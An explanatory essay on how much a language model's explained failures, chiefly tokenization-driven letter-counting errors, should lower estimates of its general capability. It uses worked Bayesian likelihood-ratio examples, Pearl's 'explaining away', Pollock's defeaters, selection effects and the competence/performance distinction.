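# Do Narrow, Explained Failures of Language Models Tell Us About Their General Capability?

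## Letter counting, tokens and the question they raise

In 2024, many AI chatbots gave the wrong answer, usually two, to the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" These chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Screenshots spread on social media that August, and Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected examples from several chatbots. According to Yank-Jacobs's *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026), most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

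In a viral exchange, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", added them up to three, and still said that "strawberry" has two. The exchange prompted the blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024). Legoktm got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT, but got the right one after typing the letters with spaces between them, and again after asking ChatGPT to write and run a short program that counted the r's. This is strange by human standards, because anyone who can write a program to count letters can also count them.

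People often cited the episode in arguments about how capable these models are. Some took it as proof that the models are much weaker than they look, others as a quirk of how the models receive text. The more general question is how far a failure should lower our estimate of a model's general capability when we know that its cause lies inside the system or in how the system receives its input. General capability here means how well a model does across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody has tested yet. The untested tasks are the ones that matter for the argument, since we can look up the results for the others.

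### From letters to numbers

A language model computes with numbers, so software has to turn text into numbers first. The simplest scheme gives each character its own number, but this produces long sequences, and a model can take in only a limited length at once. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) show in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* that a thousand characters of Shakespeare become a thousand numbers. Giving each whole word a number also fails because people keep coining words, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens To Agents*, and no fixed list can hold them all. Most models therefore use chunks of intermediate size, called tokens, and the step that cuts text into tokens is called tokenization.

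Developers usually choose the chunks with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (roughly, single letters) and repeatedly merges the most common pair. Karpathy and Turgutlu work through the string aaabdaaabac. The most common pair is aa, so a new symbol Z replaces it, giving ZabdZabac. Then Y replaces ab, giving ZYdZYac, and X replaces ZY, giving XdXac. The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary has grown from four to seven. Developers run the same procedure over a large body of text until the vocabulary is as big as they want. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that was 50,257 tokens; Barolo gives 50,000 to 200,000 as the typical range.

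Frequent strings end up as single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, found one token for "trumpet" and four for "flugelhorn" (fl, ug, el, horn). When legoktm put "strawberry" through the tokenizer of GPT-4, it came out as three:

| Token | Number the model receives | r's in the token |
|---|---|---|
| str | 496 | 1 |
| aw | 675 | 0 |
| berry | 15717 | 2 |

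Each number identifies a row in a large table. The row is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training, and the rest of the model works with that list. You can't tell from the number 15717 that the chunk contains two r's. A model can use this fact only if it learned it in training, from text that reveals the spelling.

The model must also learn a word's spelling many times, because spaces, capitals and punctuation all change how the word is split into tokens. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) count 22 different tokens across a short list of ways "strawberry" can appear in GPT-4's input. Other models split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports four to nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism".

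### One pass and many passes

In a single pass, the model runs the tokens, now converted to lists of numbers, through a fixed stack of layers and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested letter counting in this form. It gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", ran one pass, and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct counts were one, two and three in equal shares, so blind guessing would score 33%. The models scored close to that. They were small open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and they could not write out any steps before answering.

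A model writes one token, then runs again with that token added to its input. This offers a way around the limits of a single pass. If the model first writes s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y with spaces between the letters, each letter can become a separate token, and later passes can work from those tokens. Developers now train many models to write long intermediate text before they answer. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* calls these "reasoning tokens". Users pay for them but do not see them in the answer.

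Written reasoning helps, but the model can make mistakes there too. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) includes a trace in which a model first gives the length of "strawberry" as eight letters, then spells it s-t-r-a-w-b-r-e-r and counts nine, and reaches the correct ten only after several more attempts. So a wrong count in one pass is a different finding from a wrong count after a page of working, even for the same model and word.

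### The contrast in 2026

By 2026 most models correctly answered that "strawberry" has three r's. This is weak evidence that they had learned to count letters, because the question was so well known that developers may have trained models on the answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* raised this suspicion in July. Rabe and colleagues found that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of the question. In June, Yank-Jacobs could still get ChatGPT to miscount the n's in the days of the week, and Google's AI Overview was reporting that "Google" contained p's.

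The best-known failure of the year involved speech. On July 8 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a model for spoken conversation, and a content creator known as Husk promptly asked it how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered two. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes another attempt, which Husk posted on September 13. ChatGPT's voice mode answered three, spelled the word aloud correctly, and gave three again. Husk repeatedly pointed out the four e's, but ChatGPT did not correct its answer. It eventually said "Alright" and fell silent, but when Husk asked whether it now agreed, it said no and repeated that there were three.

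About three weeks later, on October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that AI had produced, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, concerns systems of equations of the form x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> = b<sub>ij</sub> (mod p), where p is a large constant. The conjecture is that when some choice of the x's satisfies 99% of the equations, finding a choice that satisfies even 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This statement comes from a talk abstract that the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method already does.

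The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the proof's central construction "completely new" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, so these systems are uneven in more than spelling. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

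The claim that AI can settle the Unique Games Conjecture but cannot count to four uses "AI" for more than one system. In the video, ChatGPT named GPT-6 as its underlying model, but an OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode was running GPT-Live-1, an older model. GPT-Live-1 can pass harder questions to a stronger model in the background, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains, but it did not do so in the video. Husk asked why pushback from a user would not trigger the handover, and the employee conceded that this was a good point. The voice mode had also lagged behind earlier, using a model from the era of GPT-4o until July 2026, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted.

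Any conclusion about capability depends on which system failed. ChatGPT is a product with several models behind it, and voice users can choose between Instant, Medium and High reasoning. The "seventeen" video is good evidence about GPT-Live-1 answering on its own, but weak evidence about GPT-6. Nothing links GPT-Live-1 to the proof. Husk also spoke the word aloud, so an explanation based on how software splits typed text may not apply. The video is still fair evidence about the product, because Husk was using ChatGPT as OpenAI ships it. Landymore doubts that many users know their questions sometimes go to an inferior model.

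Distinguishing between the systems does not resolve the puzzle, because in 2024 the same chatbot wrote a correct program for counting r's but miscounted them when it did not use the program.

### Two readings of a miscount

On one reading, letter counting tests only the tokenizer. Karpathy and Turgutlu write, "Why can't LLM spell words? Tokenization." FastML's *How many letters R are there in the word STRAWBERRY?* compares the task to asking someone how many e's are in 77. The digits contain none, and a person will find four only by expanding them to "seventy-seven". Getting this wrong would not show a lack of intelligence, and a model that receives "strawberry" as the token IDs 496, 675 and 15717 is in a similar position.

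This reading holds only if splitting the text into tokens causes the error, so that the miscount would go away if the letters arrived separately and nothing else changed. The results legoktm got by typing the letters with spaces between them suggest this, but they come from a handful of tries with one chatbot, and legoktm reports only mixed success with the trick at other times.

The defence that "it's only the tokenizer" also requires that tokenization cause problems only in spelling tasks. Karpathy and Turgutlu also blame tokenization for poor arithmetic, weak performance in languages other than English, and GPT-2's trouble with Python. If they are right, the defence is weak, because tokenization affects much more than trick questions.

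The tokenizer reading does not need the stronger claim that tokens make counting impossible, which is false. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof. Cut a string x into tokens z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>n</sub>, and write #<sub>a</sub> for the number of times the letter a occurs. Then

#<sub>a</sub>(x) = #<sub>a</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>) + … + #<sub>a</sub>(z<sub>n</sub>).

Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts of every token and add them up, without handling individual letters. For the r's in "strawberry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. But the model has to learn those counts, and Rabe and colleagues argue that learning them from ordinary text is inefficient. Experiments are needed to show whether this is what goes wrong in practice. Yank-Jacobs doubts it, since "strawberry" is a common word whose tokens should be familiar to any model.

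On the other reading, the miscount is a sign of a deeper problem in the model. Datta and colleagues write that if models cannot do such elementary operations reliably, their more complex reasoning "may rest on unstable foundations". The worry is natural because a long argument consists of many small steps, and small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and no errors are corrected, the chance that a hundred steps are all right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

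This reading also depends on three conditions. Letter counting has to share some machinery with the complex task, such as a mechanism that keeps a running tally or carries a stored fact through to the answer. It also has to be elementary for the model. Children learn spelling before algebra, but a model trained on tokens does not learn them in that order. Finally, the failure has to persist when the model can write out and correct its work, as it does on complex tasks. Near-chance scores from small models answering in a single pass do not establish that the failure persists in a large model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens.

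The proofs of autumn 2026 count against the second reading but do not refute it. A Lean certificate establishes that the finished proof is correct, but the system could have made many mistakes along the way and discarded them when the checker rejected them. Most work has no such checker, so someone could accept all 372 results and still expect uncaught mistakes to cause trouble elsewhere.

The "seventeen" video gives that person more evidence. ChatGPT had already spelled out all four e's when it repeated that there were three, so the letters were in its own output. The form of the input may explain the first wrong answer, but it does not obviously explain the later ones, or why the user's corrections made no difference. The same is true of the 2024 exchange, where the model counted one r in one part of the word and two in the other, yet said the whole word had two. A defender of the tokenizer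 explanation has to trace these errors to the input as well, or treat them as separate failures with their own causes. Each separate failure would then have to be weighed by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is in a weak model than in a strong one.

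## When knowing the cause weakens the evidence

To put the likelihood ratio in symbols, write F for the failure, H for the hypothesis that the model has high general capability, and a vertical bar for "given that". The ratio is then

P(F | not-H) / P(F | H).

If weak models miscount letters six times as often as strong ones, the ratio is 6 and a miscount is decent evidence of weakness. If both miscount equally often, the ratio is 1 and a miscount is no evidence either way, however silly the answer looks. So it isn't enough to know that weak models often make the mistake, since strong models may make it just as often. (Test designers ask the same thing of exam questions, under the name of item discrimination.)

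Some statisticians base their account of evidence on this comparison. Their "law of likelihood" holds that data support whichever hypothesis makes them more probable, and many of them add that the ratio measures how strong the support is. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) rejects this account and notes that Richard Royall, a leading defender of the law, generally applies it only to simple hypotheses, meaning ones that fix an exact probability for each observation. "High general capability" is not a simple hypothesis. A model can be capable in many ways, some of which include terrible spelling, so P(F | H) is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely we think each one is. Two careful people can choose different weights and get different ratios. The figures below are therefore invented, and they show how far the conclusion moves when one of them changes.

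### One miscount, with and without a cause

Suppose we start undecided, with P(H) = 0.5, and see a model miscount. We have no idea why it did so. We think a highly capable model would fail this way with probability 0.1, and any other model with probability 0.6. Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | F) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.14.

A single wrong answer has taken us from even odds to one in seven.

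Now suppose we know of a cause, C. The model receives tokens and not letters, and this would be so whether or not it was capable. The cause makes failure likely in both cases, with probability 0.85 for a highly capable model and 0.95 for any other. Then

P(H | F, C) = (0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.425 / 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

Knowing the cause lowers the likelihood ratio from 6 to about 1.12, so the same wrong answer barely changes our estimate of the model's general capability. It also raises the overall probability we give the miscount from 0.35 to 0.9, so we would expect the failure whether or not the model is generally capable.

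The ratio does not depend on the starting point. Someone who has seen a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture might begin at P(H) = 0.9. For that person the unexplained miscount brings H down to 0.6, and the explained one only to 0.89. The two people end up in different places but can agree on how much the miscount was worth. (That is how they ought to revise their estimates; how people do revise them is a separate, empirical matter.)

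### Alarms, earthquakes and wet pavements

The computer scientist Judea Pearl helped make this pattern of reasoning standard in artificial intelligence, under the name "explaining away". Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* illustrates it with a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones to say she can hear a burglar alarm from the direction of his house. Holmes heads home, worried about a burglary. He remembers that an earthquake triggered the alarm last time, and on the way he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake 200 miles away. A burglary now looks less likely, because the earthquake explains away the alarm.

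Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated. Kim and Pearl point out that before the neighbour's call, seismic data would not have changed Holmes's estimate of the chance of a burglary. The two become linked only once he knows the alarm has gone off, because either could have set it off, and evidence for one makes the other less necessary as an explanation.

Letter counting has the same structure, with the miscount as the alarm, weakness as the burglar and tokenization as the earthquake. If strong and weak models both read tokens, learning that a model reads tokens tells us nothing about its capability unless we have seen it miscount. If we have, learning this restores some of the confidence that the miscount took away. It cannot restore more than the miscount took away, at least if the cause is equally common in strong and weak models and does not make weak models less likely to fail.

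People who say "it's only the tokenizer" usually want a stronger claim, which philosophers call screening off. The term comes from work on common causes by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, published in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* sets it out, C screens off A from B when A and B are uncorrelated given C:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

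Once we know C, learning A doesn't change the probability of B. Pearl and Russell (2010) give an everyday example in *Bayesian Networks*. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, these affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Season and slipperiness are therefore correlated. But if we already know that the pavement is wet, learning the season doesn't change the probability that it is slippery (so long as it never freezes).

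If tokenization screened off a miscount from capability in this way, the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1 and H would stay at 0.5. Pearl and Russell's general rule shows why this condition is hard to meet. In a network of causes, each variable is independent of everything that is not among its effects, given *all* of its direct causes. Tokenization may be only one direct cause of a miscount. Capability may be another, for instance because a more capable model is more likely to spell the word out first. If so, knowing about the tokens leaves part of the link between capability and miscounting in place, which in the worked example is the gap between 0.85 and 0.95. That gap would close only if tokenization affected the result so strongly that capability made no difference.

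Finding a cause can even make matters worse for the model. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, showed that confirming one cause sometimes raises belief in another, and that the direction depends on how the causes interact. They named the relevant property product synergy. For a miscount, with the cause equally common in strong and weak models, it comes down to a comparison of two likelihood ratios. The cause explains the failure away if

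P(F | not-H, C) / P(F | H, C) < P(F | not-H, not-C) / P(F | H, not-C).

In the example, the ratio with the cause present is 1.12, well below 6, so the condition holds. But suppose capable models nearly always get round the tokenizer by writing out the letters before they count, and other models don't. The capable models might then fail with probability 0.12 even with the cause present, while the others still fail with probability 0.95. The ratio is now about 7.9, which is above 6, and the probability of H falls to about 0.11 instead of 0.14. The explanation is correct, but the failure is still strong evidence against H, because a capable model would probably have worked around the cause.

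### Red lights

Philosophers reached a similar idea by studying reasons. John Pollock studied what he called prima facie reasons, which support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and the considerations that can defeat them. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater "attacks the connection" between the reason and the conclusion, and leaves open whether the conclusion is true.

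His example is an object that looks red, which is a prima facie reason to think that it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they aren't. You now have no good reason to think it is red, but you also have no reason to think it isn't, since red things look red under red light too.

When a model miscounts the letters in a word, a critic may conclude that it is weak. Proof that the same model solved a hard theorem would be a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that the conclusion is false. The fact that the model never received the letters is an undercutting defeater, because it only weakens the miscount as evidence for that conclusion. People often confuse the two when they defend a model. If tokenization explains the miscount, the critic loses one argument that the model is weak, but the defender still needs other evidence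 that it is strong, since weak models miscount too.

Pollock's system also allows defeaters to be defeated. In his account, a conclusion stands if the steps leading to it stand and everything that would defeat it has been defeated. If someone separates the letters so that each arrives as its own token, and the model still miscounts at the same rate, that result defeats the tokenizer explanation and restores the original inference from miscount to weakness. The "seventeen" video is a somewhat similar case, because the voice mode repeated its wrong count after spelling the word out.

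Pollock did not want to express the strength of arguments as probabilities. Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, notes that Pollock's reasons and defeaters gained much wider acceptance than this view, and restates them within standard probability theory. In probability terms, an undercutting defeater pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. This helps here because Pollock's categories mark an inference as defeated or undefeated (with a provisional status for ties), whereas a tokenizer explanation might remove nearly all of a miscount's force as evidence or only a third of it.

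The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that the usual rule for updating probabilities cannot represent undercutting. Suppose you see a bike and learn that it is red. Beforehand, your opinion about whether your colour vision was working was independent of your opinion about the bike's colour. Updating on "the bike is red" cannot link the two, so if you later find out that your colour vision was faulty, the rule does not make you withdraw your belief about the bike. Weisberg took this as a reason to reject the rule. Miller replies that the rule is only one part of a probabilistic account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve the independence.

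The dispute matters in practice when someone judging a model from its errors records a conclusion as though it were an observation. If they see the wrong answer and record only "it can't count", they have no observation to reinterpret when the cause comes to light. Recording "it answered two" would let them revise their conclusion, because either weakness or tokenization could have caused that answer.

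### An explanation that may be wrong

The drop from a ratio of 6 to 1.12 assumed that we knew the cause. Usually somebody has proposed one, and it sounds right. Let the explanation have a 0.7 chance of being correct, independently of H, and use the original figures for the case where it is wrong. Then

P(F | H) = 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.625

P(F | not-H) = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.845

and H falls to 0.625 / (0.625 + 0.845), or about 0.43. So a plausible explanation already does most of the work of a certain one.

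The 0.43 depends on when we assigned the 0.7. The calculation treats 0.7 as our confidence in the explanation *before* seeing the miscount. Since the explanation predicted the miscount, seeing it also raises our confidence in the explanation, to about 0.86. Often, though, people look for an explanation after a model fails, and settle on 0.7 with the failure already in mind. In that case, the right answer is the average of the two earlier results, weighted by that confidence: 0.7 × 0.47 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.37. Using 0.43 would count the failure twice in favour of the explanation.

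Explanations thought up afterwards are also weak because they always fit. Anyone who wants to excuse a model already knows what the error was, so they can find some feature of its input or training that would have produced it. A proposed cause deserves its 0.7 only if it predicts something else, such as which other words the model will get wrong, or that removing the cause will stop the errors.

### What the cause itself reveals

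So far the cause has been equally likely in strong and weak models. For tokenization this is roughly right, since most developers use it whatever the quality of their models. For other causes it is wrong. Suppose the explanation for a string of errors is that the model never checks its work, and suppose 40% of highly capable models have this habit against 80% of the rest. We then have two pieces of evidence, and their ratios multiply:

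[P(C | not-H) / P(C | H)] × [P(F | not-H, C) / P(F | H, C)] = 2 × 1.12 ≈ 2.2.

The probability of H falls to about 0.31, and almost all of the drop comes from the cause. In the extreme case, the cause screens off the failure and the probability of H still falls to a third. "The failure adds nothing once you know the cause" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, because the cause may itself be evidence against H. In Pollock's terms, discovering the cause can undercut the old argument for weakness and also supply a new one.

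A cause can also lower general capability directly, by affecting other tasks. Suppose a model gets 90% of tasks right where the cause plays no part and 30% where it does. If the cause affects 1% of tasks, the model succeeds on about 89% overall, which wouldn't change anyone's opinion of it. If the cause affects 30% of tasks, the overall figure falls to 72%. The model then gets more than a quarter of its tasks wrong, even if every other model shares the cause and there are excellent engineering reasons for it. This is why the claim that tokenization also harms arithmetic and languages other than English is much more serious than any number of errors in counting the letters in "strawberry".

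Our estimate may already include some of that damage. If we judged a model by its scores on arithmetic and Hindi, and it used the same tokenizer on those tests, then learning why it did badly gives us no reason to mark it down again. The discovery matters for tasks that nobody has tested, where it gives us a new reason to expect trouble.

Finally, a real cause may account for only some of the errors. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in 60 of 100 words, and still miscounts 20 when it is given the letters one by one. Tokenization might be responsible for 40 of the failures. The other 20 are still unexplained, and we have to weigh them like any other unexplained failures.

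In the worked example, H was at 0.47 after the first miscount with the cause present. If we then give the same model the word with its letters separated, the original figures of 0.1 and 0.6 apply. Another failure lowers H to about 0.13, while a correct answer raises it to about 0.67, higher than where we started. (Both figures assume that the two results are independent for a model of given capability.) The retry moves the estimate far more than the original failure did, and it usually takes little effort. To be a fair test, it has to remove the obstacle but leave the counting to the model, so the user can separate the letters but can't hint at the answer.

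Repeating the test *without* removing the cause is less useful, though the evidence can still accumulate. Suppose the model miscounts ten different words, each with a ratio of 1.12. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 3 and lower H to 0.25. But if a single fact about the model explains all ten miscounts, such as that it never learned the spelling of its tokens, the last nine add nothing and H stays at 0.47. Ten screenshots of the same mistake are often closer to this second case.

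### Failures that people went looking for

Most famous failures became known because somebody searched for them, or because millions of people used a chatbot and the funniest result spread. The discussion so far leaves out this selection.

Take two models, one that fails on 0.5% of prompts and one that fails on 5%. The second is ten times as error-prone. If we pick one prompt at random and the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.005 = 10, which is good evidence that we have the worse model. Now suppose that someone tries 1,000 prompts and shows us one failure, without saying how many others there were. All we have learned is that 1,000 tries produced at least one failure. The better model would produce none with probability 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.007, and the worse one would practically never produce none. The likelihood ratio is

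(1 − 0.95<sup>1000</sup>) / (1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>) ≈ 1 / 0.993 ≈ 1.007.

The screenshot is almost worthless as evidence about which model we have, although it is perfectly genuine. The effect sets in gradually as the search gets longer:

| Prompts tried | Chance of at least one failure, better model | Chance of at least one failure, worse model | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is the better model, starting from 0.5 |
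|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 6.7 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.007 | 0.498 |

The person with the 1,000 prompts had excellent evidence but discarded nearly all of it. We would expect about five failures from the better model and about fifty from the worse one, so the full count would be enough to tell them apart. Nobody knows how many tries it took to get the viral examples, but the number is surely large.

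Philosophers of epidemiology disagree about whether unreported or separate tests should change our minds. Suppose a study finds a statistically significant link between an exposure and an illness, and we then learn that researchers also tested the same exposure against other, independent outcomes. Matthew Kotzen argues that our confidence in the original link should stay the same even once we know the other results, while Effingham and Price argue that it can change, depending on what those results are.

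Kotzen's position is most attractive when the question concerns one particular link, because a null result about some other illness seems irrelevant. But when we use a failed prompt to judge general capability, the hypothesis is about how the model does across all prompts, so the 999 we didn't see bear on it directly. Selection weakens the evidence much less when the claim is narrower. If Husk's followers all ask the voice mode about "seventeen" and all hear the wrong number, they have good evidence that it fails on "seventeen", but they have learned little about how often it fails on questions that nobody has made famous.

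The same arithmetic applies to successes, which companies select as eagerly as critics select failures. A demonstration chosen from 1,000 attempts shows only that the model can succeed at least once in 1,000. But selection weakens the evidence only when a weak system, given as many tries, would also have produced an example. A weak model given a million attempts at the Unique Games Conjecture would almost certainly produce a million bad proofs, so a correct proof is strong evidence of ability in the system that found it, even if someone picked it from many failed attempts. Selection does weaken the evidence from a miscount picked from many correct answers, because capable systems also make occasional silly mistakes.

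Knowing the cause of a failure also changes which examples people find. Once users had heard about tokens, they could look for words likely to cause tokenization problems and choose the ones where the answer would look most absurd. Because these examples were selected for their cause, they are good for studying tokenization but greatly overstate how often an ordinary user will run into the problem.

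### Questions to ask of a failure

Each quantity in the argument corresponds to something that we can try to find out about an actual failure.

1. *Is the cause established?* This decides how far we may move from the ratio for an unexplained failure towards the ratio for an explained one. An experiment that removes the cause is worth more than a story that fits.
2. *Would it defeat an able system too?* This is P(F | H, C), and the defence of the model fails if it is low. Systems whose ability is not in doubt, including people, are the natural comparison.
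3. *How far does the cause reach?* A cause that touches many tasks lowers general capability whether or not it excuses the failure that led to its discovery. It also matters whether the cause is commoner in weak systems.
4. *Does the failure survive a fair chance to work round it?* Errors that remain once the model has the letters, or the time to write out its steps, need another explanation.
5. *How did someone find the example?* We need the number of tries and the rule for choosing what to report, or else a count of failures on prompts that somebody fixed in advance.

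It makes sense to check first how someone found the example, because this is usually the easiest thing to check. If they tried things until one failed, the likelihood ratio for general capability may already be close to 1, and the model's defenders don't need to cite the tokenizer to discount the failure.

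## Telling a lack of ability from a flaw in the test

"The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence, but most readers can't make sense of it at first. It means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The more common explanation for the difficulty is that English grammar allows clauses to be stacked to any depth, but readers run out of memory. A linguist might instead conclude that the grammar forbids stacking them this deep. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), which uses this example, points out that the memory explanation also accounts for people's slow reactions and errors, whereas a ban in the grammar would only make the sentence unacceptable.

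Chomsky (1965) called a speaker's knowledge of a language *competence* and their use of it *performance*. Memory limits and distraction affect performance. Chomsky wanted a grammar to describe the competence of an ideal speaker unaffected by them, so what real people say is only evidence about competence, and is sometimes misleading.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A machine may do worse than a person because it lacks some knowledge, or because of "superficial constraints on demonstrating that knowledge". Firestone drew examples from image classification and called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines work under equivalent constraints.

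*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) distinguishes performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A system can perform well without competence or badly despite having it, just as a student can pass a test by cheating or fail one by panicking.

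Millière and Rathkopf complain that, with language models, researchers apply the distinction almost exclusively to successes. People ask whether a model that does well had memorized the answers, but they tend to assume that a model that does badly lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this assumption "auxiliary oversight" because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are things a test requires or imposes that can cause failure but are not part of the ability being tested. In Pollock's terms, an auxiliary factor is an undercutting defeater.

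### What else can cause a failure

Some auxiliary factors are extra demands in the task. To test whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied", we can ask it which sentence is better and have it answer 1 or 2, or we can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on six models and found that comparing probabilities nearly always gave the better score. A model could therefore assign the right sentence a higher probability and still answer the question wrongly. Millière and Rathkopf count the question as a genuine demand because it lowers the score, and as auxiliary because judging sentences is separate from keeping track of grammar.

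Other failures come from limits on computation at the time of answering. Millière and Rathkopf's clearest example is Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the experimenter allows before it produces a word. In the test sentence, someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. The model favours "jars" after a few rounds, but switches to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it is given more rounds and nothing else is changed.

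This example is relevant to an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir, quoted by Hu and Levy, that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". People can recover from a misreading if they get more time. On Katzir's view, a language model computes the same probabilities from the same text however long we wait, so there is no gap between what it can do and what it does. *Large Language Models as Proxies* similarly argues that there is no reason to think more time or working memory would change how models handle agreement or stacked clauses. That is a fair description of a model answering in a single pass, but not of Huginn-0125, or of the many current models that write out reasoning before they answer and do better when they can write more.

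Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on small models that learned modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). These models first memorized the sums they saw in training. Later they developed a general method for adding, but the memorized answers interfered with it, so scores on new sums stayed low until further training removed the memorization. Before that, someone looking only at the scores would have had reason to think the models had no general method. Finding such a cause takes evidence from inside the model. One source is a probe, a simple classifier that can sometimes detect a correct answer the model never gives.

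### Keys, men and cabinets

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences like this. A model got a verb right if it gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

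The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb when the sentence left out the words "near the cabinet". When those words were included, all four models fell below chance in one condition, where a singular subject stands between two plural nouns (the keys, the man, the cabinets). People stay above chance on such sentences, although they also find the inner verb harder than the outer one. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models of this type have a shortcoming in recursive processing, which means handling structures nested inside others of the same kind.

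The human results came from a study by Lakretz and others, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), which used Italian. The difference in language may not matter much. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher who compares models with people, noticed a bigger difference. The participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the test sentence.

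Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences before each test item. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes the results for two versions of Chinchilla, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The larger version did better than people on almost every structure. Eight examples improved both models significantly. According to Lampinen, two examples contain less information than the human participants received.

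Both Chinchilla models are much larger than GPT-2, so comparing the two studies mixes the effect of examples with the effect of size. The gain from two examples to eight avoids this problem because the models are the same. Two sentences seem far too few to have taught the models the grammar. More probably, they indicated what kind of sentence to expect, much as instructions do for a person. Researchers could not have made the original comparison fair by withholding help from everyone, because people have to be told what to do in this experiment.

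Lakretz and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that language models lack the ability to do this task. It is still good evidence that GPT-2 makes this error when no examples precede the text. Lappin also cites an argument by Oh and Linzen that models now outdo people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text, while people rely on limited memory. When people lose track of nested clauses, linguists blame memory rather than a lack of grammatical competence. It would be inconsistent not to treat models the same way when there is equally good evidence that something other than a lack of competence causes their errors.

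### Shuffled alphabets

The other dispute, over letter-string analogies, is harder to settle. In these puzzles, a solver sees a b c d change to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

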